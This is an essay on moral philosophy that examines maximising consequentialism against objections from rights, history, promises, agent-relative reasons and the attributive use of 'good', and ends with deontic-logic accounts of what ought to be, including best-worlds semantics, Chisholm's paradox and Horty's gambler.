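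The adjustment may still leave some verdicts at odds with common sense. As The Philosophers' Magazine points out, Feldman's theory may still direct a sheriff to hang an innocent man if that is the only way to prevent a riot that would kill many innocent people. If everyone involved is equally undeserving of death, adjusting for desert changes the value of each death by the same amount, and several deaths are still worse than one. *Readjusting Utility for Justice*, a 2000 paper, likewise concludes that Feldman's theory remains open to versions of the old counterexamples.

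### When the best course is bad or wrong

Scoring the whole course of events keeps anyone from choosing a good state merely because they overlooked what came with it. But when every available course is bad, even the highest score may be below zero, and the manager or the sheriff may then bring about a state that nobody would say ought to obtain.

Some philosophers object to choosing the course of events with the highest total value, even when nothing is missing from the total. They can agree that a town will be better off if its sheriff hangs an innocent man, and that the sheriff has correctly counted the man's death, fear and innocence, but still say that the man has a right not to be hanged.

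## Rights, history and the denial that outcomes are simply good

If the innocent man has a right not to be hanged, the sheriff ought not to bring about the best course of events open to him. The history of a situation can also make it unjust, however good it is, and a promise can bind someone who could do more good by breaking it. Some philosophers go further and deny that one outcome can be simply better than another, in which case the maximiser's total does not measure anything.

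### How a distribution came about

Maria has ten fields and her neighbour Karl has five, because Karl sold her five of his and spent the money sailing round the world. In the next village Nina has ten fields and Otto has five, because Nina forged the deeds to five of Otto's. Otto believes his father sold them, and he is as contented as Karl. Someone who looked only at who has what today and how happy everyone is would find no difference between the villages. Most people would still say that Maria may keep her fields and that Nina ought to give five back to Otto.

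Robert Nozick gave the standard account of this difference in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under an *end-state principle* of justice, we judge a distribution only by its structure, such as how equal it is or how much happiness it contains. Under a *historical principle*, we also consider how people came to have what they have. Nozick thought that hardly anyone accepts end-state principles as the whole truth. Before we say whether a man in prison ought to have so little, we want to know what he did. Nozick's principles concern justice, not intrinsic value, but end-state objectives also leave out how a state came about.

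On Nozick's theory, a person is entitled to something if she justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it sold or gave it to her. A further principle covers how to correct past injustices. Feldman's adjustment for desert also depends on the past, but entitlement is different from desert. A woman who inherits her aunt's house is entitled to it even if she did nothing to deserve it and her neighbour deserves it far more.

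Nozick uses his best-known example to argue against all principles that require distributions to fit a pattern. It starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks just, perhaps an equal one. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to his team's home games. A million people pay to see him, and by the end of the season he has $250,000, much more than anyone else. The distribution no longer fits the pattern, but everyone who paid was entitled to the money and chose to spend it this way. Nozick concludes that the new distribution is also just, and that nobody could preserve a pattern without constantly interfering in people's lives.

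Egalitarians, among them Thomas Nagel, replied that Nozick assumes what he needs to prove, namely that the fans owned their original shares outright and had the right to pass on every cent. Someone who favours equality may hold that people own their money subject to taxes that keep inequality within limits. If so, the fans could not give Chamberlain the right to keep $250,000 untaxed, because they never had that right themselves. G. A. Cohen added in 1977 that the transfers also affect people who never bought a ticket. Nozick says that these people still have their shares, but Cohen answers that what a share is worth to someone depends partly on what others hold, since great wealth brings power, including power over children not yet born.

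I think these replies leave the Chamberlain example inconclusive, but they do not help a pure end-state principle. An egalitarian who asks whether Chamberlain has paid his taxes is also asking about history. Nina's forgery is still a reason to return Otto's fields, whether or not free exchange always preserves justice.

Scoring the whole course of events only partly helps. The forgery is part of that course, but a maximiser who counts only pleasure and pain will give it no weight if Otto never finds out and is no less happy. The maximiser could count the injustice itself as bad, and so make history part of the outcome. That would explain why it is a pity that Nina forged the deeds, but not yet why she in particular owes the fields to Otto in particular.

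### A promise worth slightly less

Moore could not explain why Anna's promise gives her a duty to repay Ben when giving the money to Carla would do equal good. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross described a similar but harder case. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, doing something else for another person would produce 1,001, and the two acts are equal in all their other consequences. Ross denied that we would then have a duty to break the promise. He thought only a much greater difference could justify breaking it.

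Ross's figures already include the damage that broken promises do to trust, which answers the objection that we side with him because we are secretly counting that damage. Nobody can measure good to one part in a thousand, but if the amount of good were all that mattered, any difference in it, however small, would settle the question, and Anna's promise would have no weight of its own. Many people who would break a trivial promise to save a life still cannot believe that.

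The maximiser might instead treat every broken promise as bad in itself and subtract, say, 10 units for each. Keeping the promise then scores 1,000, and breaking it scores 991. Now suppose that two strangers will each break an equally serious promise unless Anna breaks hers. If she keeps her promise, there are two breaches and the score is 980. If she breaks it, there is only one and the score is 991, so the maximiser must tell her to break it. But explaining that two other people had received their money would probably not satisfy Ben. Anna seems to have a special responsibility for her own promise that is more than a concern that people in general keep theirs.

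Ross's view protects the sheriff's prisoner less than one might expect. Peter Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, complains that Ross allows the judicial punishment of an innocent man when a whole nation's survival depends on it. For Ross, the duty to respect the man's rights is prima facie, so a sufficiently weighty duty to other people can override it. Geach thinks that someone who knows an act is evil will not deliberate about the right occasion for it. Ross and Geach agree that the sheriff may not hang the man for a slight gain, but they disagree about whether any gain could be large enough to justify it.

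### Claims that people have on one another

A reason is *agent-neutral* if it is a reason for anyone, as a stranger's pain gives anyone a reason to relieve it. It is *agent-relative* if it depends on who the agent is, as Anna's reason to repay Ben depends on her having promised to. Darwall argues that Moore leaves no room for agent-relative reasons, because on Moore's view the only ethical question is which states ought to exist. The agent's own position matters only because it affects what she can cause. If it is good that Jesse helps his children, it is equally good that Mervis helps hers, and Moore's theory gives Jesse no further reason to help his own.

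Suppose I am standing on your foot. Darwall describes two ways you might give me a reason to move. You might get me to see that your pain is bad, which is a reason anyone would have to end it. Or you might demand that I get off, which makes a claim on me that need not depend on my sympathy. Similarly, when a sergeant orders her platoon to fall in, the soldiers' reason to obey comes from her authority over them. They do not take her to have discovered that their standing in line would be a valuable state of affairs.

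Nothing quite like this happens with belief. If I tell you that the bridge is closed, I give you a reason to believe it only if my saying so is evidence that it is true. You would have no reason to believe it merely because I had the authority to insist. Darwall builds an ambitious argument on this contrast:

1. What we have reason to believe depends ultimately on what is true, and the truth is the same for everyone.
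2. No goal plays this part for action. However we describe a goal, we can sensibly ask whether we should pursue it, unless our description already includes an answer.
3. So reasons for action must come from within the deliberation of free agents.
4. People come to see themselves as free agents only by considering claims that others address to them, as the German philosopher J. G. Fichte argued.
5. To consider such a claim is to accept that free and rational people have the authority to make claims on one another.
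6. So anyone who deliberates as a free agent is committed to some reasons that do not come from the value of states of affairs.

Darwall only sketches the fourth step and asks what would follow if someone could establish it. I find it the least convincing part. It concerns how people acquire an idea of themselves, but an idea acquired through a relationship need not depend on that relationship for its truth. For example, a child may learn to count only because a teacher insists on it, but the truth of arithmetic does not depend on the teacher's authority.

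The examples are persuasive even without the argument. A maximiser can explain why armies give sergeants authority, since an army without it would do worse. But the maximiser must also decide what a soldier should do when disobeying an order would have slightly better results, even counting the effect on discipline. If the soldier should still obey, the order gives him a reason beyond those results. If he should disobey, the order was only information about what would be best, which is not how soldiers or sergeants understand orders.

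The prisoner's protest also fits Darwall's account. When he tells the sheriff "You can't do this to me", he is demanding something he thinks the sheriff owes him, not pointing out that his death would be bad, which the sheriff has already taken into account.

### How can it be wrong to prefer the better outcome?

Maximisers find this puzzling. The philosopher Philippa Foot, who rejected utilitarianism, admitted that it tends to "haunt even those of us who will not believe in it". She attributed this to the idea that anyone who prefers the worse of two outcomes must be making a moral mistake. The puzzle is sharpest when following a rule against some kind of act leads to more acts of that kind. Suppose a mob will hang five innocent people unless the sheriff hangs one. A maximiser will ask why, if hanging the innocent is so terrible, the sheriff should choose the course on which it happens five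 times.

In *You Don't Have to Do What's Best!*, S. Andrew Schroeder (2010) finds that maximisers say surprisingly little in favour of their principle, but that most of them appeal to rationality. If you were about to buy a well-known brand of paint and a friend showed you that the shop's own brand was cheaper, more durable, easier to apply, less harmful to the environment and a better colour for your room, it would be crazy to buy the famous brand anyway. The general argument is that if being good means having reasons in its favour, then the best option has the most reason in its favour, and choosing anything else is contrary to reason.

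Schroeder grants that something like this may be right but denies that it shows anyone is *required* to do what is best. He assumes that a person who wants only to act morally must rule out any act she knows is morally forbidden. He then describes a case in which you have a rescue boat and time to reach only one of 26 islands before a hurricane kills everyone still on them. Island A has 99 people on it. One of the other 25 islands has 100, but you don't know which, and the rest are empty.

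Going to island A would save 99 people for certain, while going to any other island has one chance in 25 of saving 100 people and otherwise saves no one. Obviously you should go to A. But if you are required to do what is in fact best, going to A is forbidden, because you know that a trip to some other island would save one more life. Most maximisers therefore say that we ought to maximise *expected* value, which weights the value of each possible result by its probability. Going to A then comes out best, since going to any other island saves an average of only 4 people.

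The maximiser must now say whose information determines the probabilities. If the agent's actual beliefs determine them, a driver who never wonders whether anyone is behind her car does nothing forbidden when she reverses into a pedestrian. So the maximiser has to require her to maximise expected value in light of what she *ought* to believe. Schroeder argues that this "ought" is partly moral. Last Wednesday you may have ordered pasta and promised to feed your neighbour's cats, and experienced both equally vividly. Your evidence is equally good in both cases, but only forgetting the promise is a failing, because promises matter morally and lunch orders usually do not. A maximiser who hoped to explain every duty by the value of results therefore has to assume a duty from the start.

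Even granting that duty, Schroeder thinks the appeal to rationality fails. The maximiser seems to reason that the driver ought to believe there may be someone behind her car, that if she believed it she would be irrational not to look, and that she is therefore required to look. Schroeder shows that reasoning of this form is invalid. Suppose you have promised to help in a laboratory full of poisonous gas. An antidote will protect you if you go in, but if you take it and stay away, you will start an epidemic. You ought to go in, and if you go in, you ought to take the antidote. It doesn't follow that you ought to take it, because you may be about to break your promise and stay away.

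The laboratory case shows that the form of reasoning is bad, but the driver's case differs because looking behind the car is a good idea whatever she believes, whereas the antidote is disastrous if you fail in your first duty. A maximiser could say that this is why the driver ought to look, and stop claiming that anyone who does less than the best is irrational. That would save the requirement but give up the argument from the paint shop, and Schroeder complains that maximisers have not given us another argument.

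He sees two ways for them to continue. They can base the requirement on something other than goodness. The eighteenth-century clergyman William Paley held that we must maximise happiness because God commands it, and the economist John Harsanyi held that we must maximise average welfare because people would agree to do so under fair conditions. Or they can drop the requirement. Alastair Norcross and others defend *scalar* consequentialism, on which acts are better or worse, and we have more or less reason to do them, but there is no further fact about which ones we must do. On this view, the manager of Lucy's building can correctly rank afternoon practice above no practice, and no practice above practice at night, but it doesn't follow that he must choose the afternoon.

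Schroeder leaves aside cases in which producing the best outcome would violate someone's rights, so he has not shown that the sheriff must spare the prisoner. But if he is right, the maximiser cannot infer "you must hang him" from "hanging him would be best" just by asking how it could be reasonable to do otherwise.

### Good as what?

Another answer is that the maximiser's puzzle comes from a confusion about the word "good". If no outcome is simply better than any other, then respecting a right never means choosing a worse outcome.

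In *Good and Evil*, Geach distinguishes two kinds of adjective. "Red" is *predicative*, because calling something a red book makes two separate claims, one about its colour and one about what kind of thing it is. "Big" is *attributive*, because "this is a big flea" does not divide into two claims like this. If it did, we could infer from the fact that a flea is an animal that a big flea is a big animal. Geach argues that "good" is also attributive. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you can conclude that it is a red car. But you could not find out that something is a good car by learning from one person that it is good and from another that it is a car.

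So we need to know what kind of thing we are talking about before we can call it good. The kind is often clear from context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Four Complications about Attributive Good* gives the example of people who watch Sue dance and say that she is good. They mean that she is a good dancer, though she may be a bad human being. Geach thinks that philosophers who say "pleasure is good" and refuse to supply a kind have not given "good" any meaning.

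Geach concludes that "event" is too empty a word to set a standard of goodness. Caesar's murder was bad as something that befell a living creature, but good as the fate of someone who hoped people would worship him as a god. As an act of the murderers, it may have been either. Geach thinks it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad *event*. He would presumably say that Lucy's happiness in the noisy building is good for Lucy and bad for her neighbours, and that there is no further question whether it is good in itself. This would remove both Tucker's counterexample to Moore and the principle it was meant to refute.

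Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the objection from the 1990s onwards. A Norwegian tennis player who also plays chess is a Norwegian chess player, but a good tennis player who also plays chess may not be a good chess player. Thomson held that whatever is good is good in some way, and that nothing is just plain good. Goodness need not be relative to a kind, since a thing can also be good to eat or good for a person. As she read Moore, he began with a property that all good things share, derived from it a relation of being better, and then defined right action as whatever makes the world better. If there is no such property, he cannot derive the relation or define right action in this way.

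Foot reached a related conclusion in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985) by asking when people speak of good states of affairs. A gambler may call it a good thing that a certain horse won, but this reflects the gambler's interests. In morality, Foot thought, such talk belongs to particular virtues, above all benevolence. A benevolent person who hears of a flood hopes as many people as possible will survive, and can naturally say it would be better if five were saved than if one was. But justice limits what a benevolent person may aim at. A person who is both just and benevolent does not wish for someone to kill one person to save five, and so has no reason to call that the better state of affairs.

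Maximisers may answer that we can rank these outcomes by considering a case in which nobody causes the death. If a falling rock kills one climber but diverts an avalanche from five others, a kind onlooker will be both sorry and relieved. They would add that the outcome is just as good if somebody pushed the rock. Foot could accept the onlooker's relief in the first case but deny that it carries over to the second. What the maximiser calls the same outcome now includes a murder, and no virtue directs us to weigh that murder against the five rescues and be pleased with the net result.

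### In defence of plain goodness

Moore's defenders say these critics attack a view he did not hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman argues that Geach's tests are less straightforward than they look. He adds that Moore's intrinsic goodness is a particular, moral kind of goodness rather than plain goodness. If so, Moore can agree with Thomson that whatever is good is good in some way.

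Tucker, in *Simply Good* (2017), separates the property that Thomson criticises, *generic* goodness, from the one that Moore needed. Something is generically good if it is good in any respect. Tucker shows that this would be a very strange property, because everything would have it. Something that was good in no other respect would still be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some respect, and so would be good in that respect. By similar reasoning, everything would also be generically bad. Nobody could use such a property to rank outcomes. But Moore wrote in his unfinished second preface that he meant "only one of the predicates" for which people use the word "good", and that this one depends on a thing's intrinsic nature.

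Tucker does not think this is enough, because intrinsic goodness is still *absolute*. A thing that has it is good without being good for someone, for some purpose or as a member of some kind. Tucker does not try to avoid this problem by saying that Lucy's happiness is good *as a state of affairs*, because being a state of affairs, unlike being an umbrella, sets no standard for being a good one. So Tucker has to defend absolute goodness directly.

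The defence is that an adjective can be attributive in some sentences and not in others. Thomson herself discussed the example of "famous". A famous philosopher may be known only to philosophers, but Barack Obama is simply famous. Geach's examples therefore show only that "good" is *sometimes* attributive, which Moore never denied. *What Is an Attributive Adjective?* finds a more defensible idea in Geach, that an attributive adjective produces nothing true or false until we combine it with a noun. But a Moorean who thinks that "pleasure is good" is true as it stands will not grant that "good" is attributive in this sense.

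Thomson replied that we know what being simply famous is (it is being well known), but that nobody can tell us what being simply good is. Tucker answers that Moore always said intrinsic goodness has no definition, and that every theory has to leave some notions undefined. We can fairly ask that an undefined notion be useful and that we know how it connects with other notions. Moore connects intrinsic goodness both with a thing's intrinsic nature and with right action.

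I think this is the right test, but Moore's notion of intrinsic goodness passes it less easily than it once did. One of its connections was that whatever is good in itself ought to exist, which Tucker rejects. Another was that we are required to do whatever produces the most good, which Ross, Darwall and Schroeder all dispute. If both fail, the notion must rely on a weaker connection, such as that intrinsic goodness gives us a reason to value things or bring them about. That may well be enough to show that the notion makes sense, but it doesn't make the maximiser's puzzle a serious problem for people who believe in rights.

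### The argument from "good chess player"

Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, accept that earlier critics moved too quickly from the attributive uses of "good" to all its uses. They offer a new argument to the same conclusion:

1. If there is a property of being simply good, we can think about it.
2. If we can think about it, we can express it with a sentence such as "Pleasure is good".
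3. If "good" can express it there, "good" can also express it before a noun, as in "Pleasure is a good sensation".
4. "Good" never expresses it before a noun.
5. So there is no property of being simply good.

Almotahari and Hosein support the fourth step by comparing "good" with "famous". Suppose Roger Federer, who is famous, also plays a little chess. We can say, "That man is a famous chess player, though of course he isn't famous for his chess." The second half makes clear that he is simply famous and plays chess. If "good" worked this way, we could say of Torquemada, the Spanish inquisitor, that he was a good chess player, though of course not good as a chess player. They find this contradictory, and so did the people they consulted.

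It does sound contradictory, but I doubt the third step. Some English adjectives have a meaning after the verb that they lose before a noun. "The members are present" means that they are in the room, while "the present members" means the current ones. If "good" were like "present", it could express simple goodness in "pleasure is good" but not in "a good sensation". But maximisers constantly talk of good outcomes and good states of affairs, and if they gave this reply, they would have to admit that these phrases do not express what they intend.

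Richard Arneson replies more boldly that Moore could have invented a new word. Einstein needed new concepts to state his theories, and perhaps moral philosophers do too. Almotahari and Hosein answer that it is unsurprising that English had no word for the Higgs boson before physicists needed one, because nobody comes across it in daily life. But ordinary people are supposed to notice simple goodness in love, knowledge and pleasure, and to be guided by it, so it would be very odd if they had never found a way to mention it.

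Poppy Mankowitz (2024) defends Moore's side with linguistic evidence of her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that "good" is ambiguous between a moral and a non-moral sense, and that the moral sense is not relative to a kind, a standard or an end. On her view, how good something must be to count as "good" is fixed in the moral sense, but in the non-moral sense it varies with context, much as the height that counts as "tall" does.

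Almotahari and Hosein anticipated part of this. They grant that in a conversation about cheating in sport, "Federer is a good tennis player" could mean that he is a morally good person who plays tennis. If he also plays chess, it then follows that he is a good chess player in the same sense. They say this is because the conversation has supplied a particular way of being good, that of a morally good *person*, which sensations and states of affairs cannot share. So even if Mankowitz is right that people use "good" in a moral sense without relativising it to anything, maximisers also need that same sense to apply to outcomes as well as to people and their conduct. Neither side's examples seem to me to settle whether it does.

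### Scoring what is good for people

If the critics of plain goodness are right, an objective meant to score the goodness of states has nothing to measure. Almotahari and Hosein argue that ranking whole possible worlds instead doesn't solve the problem, because it is as hard to say what makes a world good as a world as it is to say what makes 57 miles an hour good simply as a speed. A world can be good for its variety of species, just as a speed can be good for getting home on time, but these are particular ways of being good rather than plain goodness.

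A maximiser could instead score outcomes by pleasure, or by how good they are *for people*, taking everyone together. It would then be clear what the objective measures. The manager could still prefer afternoon practice to night practice because it is better for the people in the building. Some philosophers deny that an outcome can be better for a group when some members gain and others lose, but Almotahari and Hosein are willing to grant that it can.

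The maximiser loses the puzzle of how it can be right to refuse a better outcome. If you are in a lifeboat with four other people who will starve unless you let them eat you, it might be better for the group if you did. You can agree with this and still say that you don't have to. You can also say that the four may not kill a sixth person for food, even though more people would survive if they did. Similarly, the sheriff can accept that hanging the innocent man would be better for the townspeople as a group, and still refuse to do it.

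## What it means to say that a state ought to obtain

A sheriff who refuses to hang an innocent man has decided what he ought to do, which is a different question from whether the man's death ought to *obtain*. People who disagree about the second question may mean different things by "ought to obtain". Moore used "ought to exist" as another name for goodness, while a maximiser who says that Lucy's happiness ought not to obtain probably means that the best course of events does not include it. Some philosophers think that both misuse "ought", because it applies only to acts.

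### Whether only acts ought to be

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard defended this strict view in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). He considered an attempt to prove to a doubter that she ought to pay her debts by showing that paying them will produce something good. Prichard thought that this proof needs a hidden premise, that what is good ought to be, because an "ought" can only come from another "ought". He rejected the premise. The word "ought", he wrote, "refers to actions and to actions alone", because we can feel bound to do only what is in our power, and only actions are directly in our power. He thought that people who complain that the world is not what it ought to be mean that God or some human being has failed to make it so.

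This translation suits some claims better than others. "There ought to be a law against loud motorcycles" may well mean that legislators ought to pass one. But an atheist who says that there ought to be no childhood disease need not be accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and she does not seem to be contradicting herself.

If Prichard is right, Moore's principle fails for a different reason from the one Tucker gives, because "ought to be" never properly applies to a state. Maximisers could accept this. Hurka (2010) points out in *Underivative Duty* that Prichard's hidden premise matters only to someone who tries to derive duty from goodness alone. A maximiser can instead treat the duty to promote whatever is good as basic, and then never needs to say that good things ought to be.

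Henry Sidgwick had already defended the usage that Prichard rejected. In *Methods of Ethics*, he distinguished a narrow sense of "ought", which applies only to what a person could bring about by willing it, from a wider sense that "cannot conveniently be discarded". In the wider sense, I ought to feel as a better man would feel in my place, even if I could not produce the feeling by willing it. Someone can also judge in this sense that a country's constitution ought to be different, without implying that any one person could change it. Sidgwick thought that judgements of both kinds can be true or false, so a claim about what ought to be is more than a wish, and anyone who denies a true one is mistaken.

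Broad (1930) drew the same distinction in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*. One of his examples is that a man ought to have felt sorrow when a relative died, though he could not feel sorrow at will. Another is that virtue ought to be rewarded.

In *The Nature of Rightness and Obligation*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), Ross answered that people do talk this way but could not seriously defend it. If the man could have formed a more affectionate character earlier, he ought to have done so. If he could not, we may say only that his lack of sorrow is bad. Unless God or human beings can and ought to reward virtue, we may say only that a world in which virtue goes unrewarded is badly arranged.

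Replacing "ought not to be" with "is bad" works for these examples but not for Lucy's moderate pleasure. That state is good, and the objection to it is that she could have been overjoyed. Ross could say that one arrangement is worse than another, but he would then be comparing alternatives rather than simply judging a state good or bad.

Giving up the wider sense also creates a problem for anyone who defines goodness using "ought". According to Hurka's *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, Sidgwick defined the good as what one ought to desire. But nobody can desire something at will, as Broad noted, so this "ought" has to be the wider one. Ross could call the wider sense improper without facing this problem because he thought goodness has no definition.

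### Truth in all the best worlds

Deontic logicians, who study how "ought", "may" and "must" behave in arguments, generally accept that "ought" can apply to states. Van Fraassen, in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, describes their starting point as the thesis that what ought to be the case is whatever holds in every ideal situation. Jaakko Hintikka developed this idea using perfect possible worlds. David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), ranked worlds from better to worse without requiring any of them to be perfect.

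On the simplest form of the resulting account, a state ought to obtain if and only if it obtains in *all* the best worlds, and it ought not to obtain if and only if it obtains in none of them. Neither definition refers to an agent.

Suppose some campers are spending a dry evening near a forest, and the evening could go in only four ways. The numbers are invented, and each total includes everything that happens.

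| World | Campers enjoy a bonfire | Barrier on the forest road is down | What else happens | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | The fire spreads to a village | −40 |
| 2 | No | No | A driver drops a cigarette, and the village burns | −45 |
| 3 | No | Yes | The campers play cards | 6 |
| 4 | No | Yes | The campers sing | 6 |

Worlds 3 and 4 are the best. The campers' enjoyment of a bonfire is good in itself, but it ought not to obtain because it obtains in neither of these worlds. The barrier is down in both, so that state ought to obtain, even though it is neither good nor bad in itself. On this account, being good in itself is neither sufficient nor necessary for a state to be one that ought to obtain. Playing cards obtains in only one of the two best worlds, so it is neither a state that ought to obtain nor one that ought not to.

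The account also supports a step in the argument about Lucy's two incompatible pleasures. If each of two states obtains in all the best worlds, then both obtain together in all of them. So if each ought to obtain, they ought to obtain together, and therefore two incompatible states cannot both be states that ought to obtain.

A less welcome consequence is that anything true in every possible world ought to be the case. For example, it ought to be that seven is prime. This does little harm, and anyone who objects can add that a state ought to obtain only if it could have failed to obtain.

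A more serious difficulty is that the account sets a very high standard. If singing made world 4 worth 7 instead of 6, the campers' playing cards would be a state that ought not to obtain, even though the evening would be pleasant. Tucker reached a similar verdict about Lucy's moderate pleasure, but not everyone will extend it to cards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists "ought", "obligatory", "best" and "the least one can do" as separate notions, and perhaps the best-worlds account describes only the most demanding of them.

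The verdicts also depend on which worlds we include. If we add a fifth world in which it rained that afternoon, the forest is too wet to burn, and the campers enjoy their bonfire safely, for a total of 12, then that world is the best and the bonfire now ought to obtain. Similarly, a defender of Moore replied that, ideally, Lucy would be happy *and* her neighbours would sleep. The defender was including worlds with thicker walls, which Tucker had left out.

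### Too much of a good thing

If we include every possible world, we face an objection that Alan McMichael raised in "Too Much of a Good Thing" (1978). It concerns people who rank worlds only by their total balance of good over evil. Lewis's *Reply to McMichael* accepts that on such a ranking very little is obligatory and almost everything is permissible.

Under Lewis's rule for conditional claims, "Given that Jesse robs the bank, he ought to return the money" is true if some world in which he robs the bank and returns the money is better than every world in which he robs it and keeps the money. If a world in which he returns it has a total value of 1,000, there is another possible world in which he keeps it, which makes things worse by 50, but strangers on another continent are happier by 60, so the total is 1,010. If there is no limit to how much happiness a world can contain, then for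 every world in which he returns the money, there is a better one in which he keeps it. So under Lewis's rule, it is not true that he ought to return it. We can make the same argument about murder or almost anything else.

Lewis replied that these results come from the ranking, not from his rule. If only the total matters, the kindness of one Martian to another can cancel out the harm I do to you, and a person who believes this should welcome the consequences. The rule determines what follows from a ranking, but choosing the ranking is "work for a moralist, not a semanticist".

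He illustrated this with someone who thinks a world is better if it contains fewer sins. Suppose every world in which Jesse robs the bank contains at least sixteen sins. Then, given the robbery, there ought not to be a seventeenth, whatever good it might do. This remains true if we use total happiness to break ties between worlds with equally many sins, because no amount of happiness can make up for an extra sin.

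Lewis doubted that any ranking would match ordinary moral opinion, since there may be no definite body of opinion to match. He thought few people have settled how much they care about totals and how much about sins.

This defends the rule, but it does not help a maximiser who believes that Jesse ought to return the money. The maximiser can get that result by comparing fewer worlds. Jesse's decision makes no difference to the strangers on the other continent, so if we compare only worlds in which they are equally happy, returning the money is better by 50. Feldman's theory restricts the comparison in this way, ranking only the worlds that are accessible to the agent. *On Chisholm's paradox* also concludes that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one, not on a perfect world. But accessibility is always relative to an agent, and the ought-to-be was supposed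 not to depend on any agent.

### World peace and the lesser evil

Feldman devotes a chapter of *Doing the Best We Can* to the ought-to-be. Feldman's examples include the beliefs that there ought to be more honesty in government and a more equal distribution of wealth. One person can do little to bring about either.

Tucker gives the example of world peace, which none of us can bring about. If we consider only the worlds that a particular person can reach, none of them is peaceful, so we cannot say that peace ought to obtain. If we instead rank all possible worlds by total value, McMichael's objection applies again, because for every peaceful world there is a better one that contains a small war and enough extra happiness elsewhere to outweigh it.

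A compromise is to hold the past and the laws of nature fixed but let everybody's future choices vary. People could then have peace if enough of them chose it. Their limited resources would also limit how much happiness they could produce, and the best worlds would plausibly be peaceful. But this compromise does not fit every claim about what ought to be. In the twelfth century, no choices people could have made would soon have ended childhood disease, yet it seems true that there ought to have been none. To make sense of that claim, we have to consider worlds in which nature is less harmful. Probably no single set of worlds fits everything people say about what ought to be.

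Conversely, an agent may be obliged to bring about a state that ought not to obtain. Suppose a river is about to burst its banks. An engineer can open a gate, which would flood a farm (value −5), or leave it shut, which would flood a street (value −8). She ought to open the gate. But it seems wrong to say that the farm ought to be under water, because in the best worlds there was less rain and both the farm and the street are dry.

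According to van Fraassen, deontic logicians had also accepted a general obligation to bring about whatever ought to be the case. The world peace example shows that this obligation must be qualified with "if we can", and the farm example shows that it does not cover everything we ought to bring about.

If we compare only the engineer's two options, however, the farm is under water in the better one, and so this state *ought* to obtain. This sounds more natural with a condition, as in "Given the flood, the water ought to go over the farm and not the street". So the gap exists only if we compare her options with something better that she could not choose.

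Conditions of this kind are surprisingly hard to express in logic. DeCew (1978), in *The Problem of Conditional Obligation*, a dissertation that Feldman supervised, discusses four sentences that Roderick Chisholm used to show this:

1. It ought to be that a certain man goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
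4. He does not go.

All four could be true, and none follows from the others. But on the most natural translation into the standard logic, the first two imply that he ought to tell his neighbours, while the last two imply that he ought not to. Other translations avoid the contradiction but make one of the sentences follow from another. On Lewis's rule, the third sentence concerns only the best worlds *in which the man stays at home*, so it doesn't conflict with what he would do in better ones. DeCew finds Lewis's approach much more plausible than those that rely on perfect worlds, but ultimately unsuccessful. She also stresses that it analyses what ought to be, whereas her own subject is what people ought to do.

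We also need to know when we may drop the condition. DeCew describes an answer by P. S. Greenspan. Suppose I ought to pay a fine if I get a parking ticket next month. Even if I will get one, it doesn't follow that I am now obliged to pay a fine next month, because I can still avoid the ticket. I am obliged outright only once it is too late to avoid the ticket. DeCew thinks Greenspan doesn't provide an adequate theory of how obligations depend on time, but the example suggests a way to settle the dispute about Lucy. Tonight nobody can thicken the walls, so her happiness ought not to obtain if it will keep forty people awake. Over the next year the landlord could soundproof the building, so the state that ought to obtain is one in which she is happy and her neighbours sleep.

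Greenspan's test is about what an agent can still change. To apply it to a claim that names no agent, we have to decide whose powers count. For example, it might be too late for Lucy to arrange soundproofing but not too late for her landlord.

### Requirements that other facts can override

In *The Ethics of Requirement* (1964), which Feldman cites in his chapter, Chisholm starts from requirements between states of affairs rather than a ranking of worlds. One state of affairs can *require* another, as making a promise requires keeping it. A further fact can override a requirement, so that the two facts together no longer require what the first required alone. Roughly, a state ought to obtain if some fact requires it and no fact overrides that requirement.

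In one of DeCew's examples, Smith has borrowed 50 dollars from Jones, and this requires Smith to pay Jones 50 dollars. If Jones forgives the loan, the borrowing and the forgiveness together do not require the payment. Suppose instead that Jones still wants the money, but Smith needs it tonight to get an injured child to hospital. The injury may then override the requirement to pay tonight.

Chisholm's requirements resemble a prima facie ought-to-be, but they need not come from the goodness of the required state. The loan can require repayment even if the money would do slightly more good elsewhere. McMichael's objection also does not arise, because Jesse's robbery requires him to return the money, and no amount of happiness among strangers on another continent overrides that requirement.

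The weakness of this approach is that it leaves open which facts require which states, and which facts override those requirements. Someone who thinks the robbery stops mattering once the strangers are happy enough can express this in Chisholm's terms too. But Lewis's account leaves just as much open, since a moralist has to supply the ranking of worlds. Both formal theories show what follows from moral judgements that people have to make in some other way.

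### The gambler

Some philosophers have hoped to explain both uses of "ought" with a single notion by taking "S ought to do A" to mean "It ought to be that S does A". John Horty objects to this in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) with the example of a gambler who has 5 dollars and may bet them. If he bets, he will have 10 dollars if he wins and nothing if he loses. If he does not bet, he will keep his 5 dollars. Suppose that only the money matters.

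In the best world, the gambler has 10 dollars, which he can get only by betting and winning. So, on the best-worlds account, it ought to be that he bets. But it does not follow that he *ought to bet*, since he cannot choose to win and may lose everything. If his chance of winning is less than half, betting will leave him with less than 5 dollars on average.

The objection may also apply to Feldman's rule about the best worlds open to an agent, which *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell 2005) treats as a refinement of early deontic logic. If the world in which the gambler wins is open to him, the rule implies that he ought to bet. Feldman's defenders can answer that this world is open to him only if the bet would win. But then what he ought to do depends on something he cannot know, and the rule has the same problem as the view that a rescuer must sail to whichever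 island really has 100 people on it.

Horty proposes instead to compare acts by their results in each circumstance that the agent does not control. One act is better than another if it does at least as well in every such circumstance and better in at least one. Betting does better than keeping the money if the gambler would win, but worse if he would lose. Neither act is better by this standard, so he is not obligated to bet or to keep the money.

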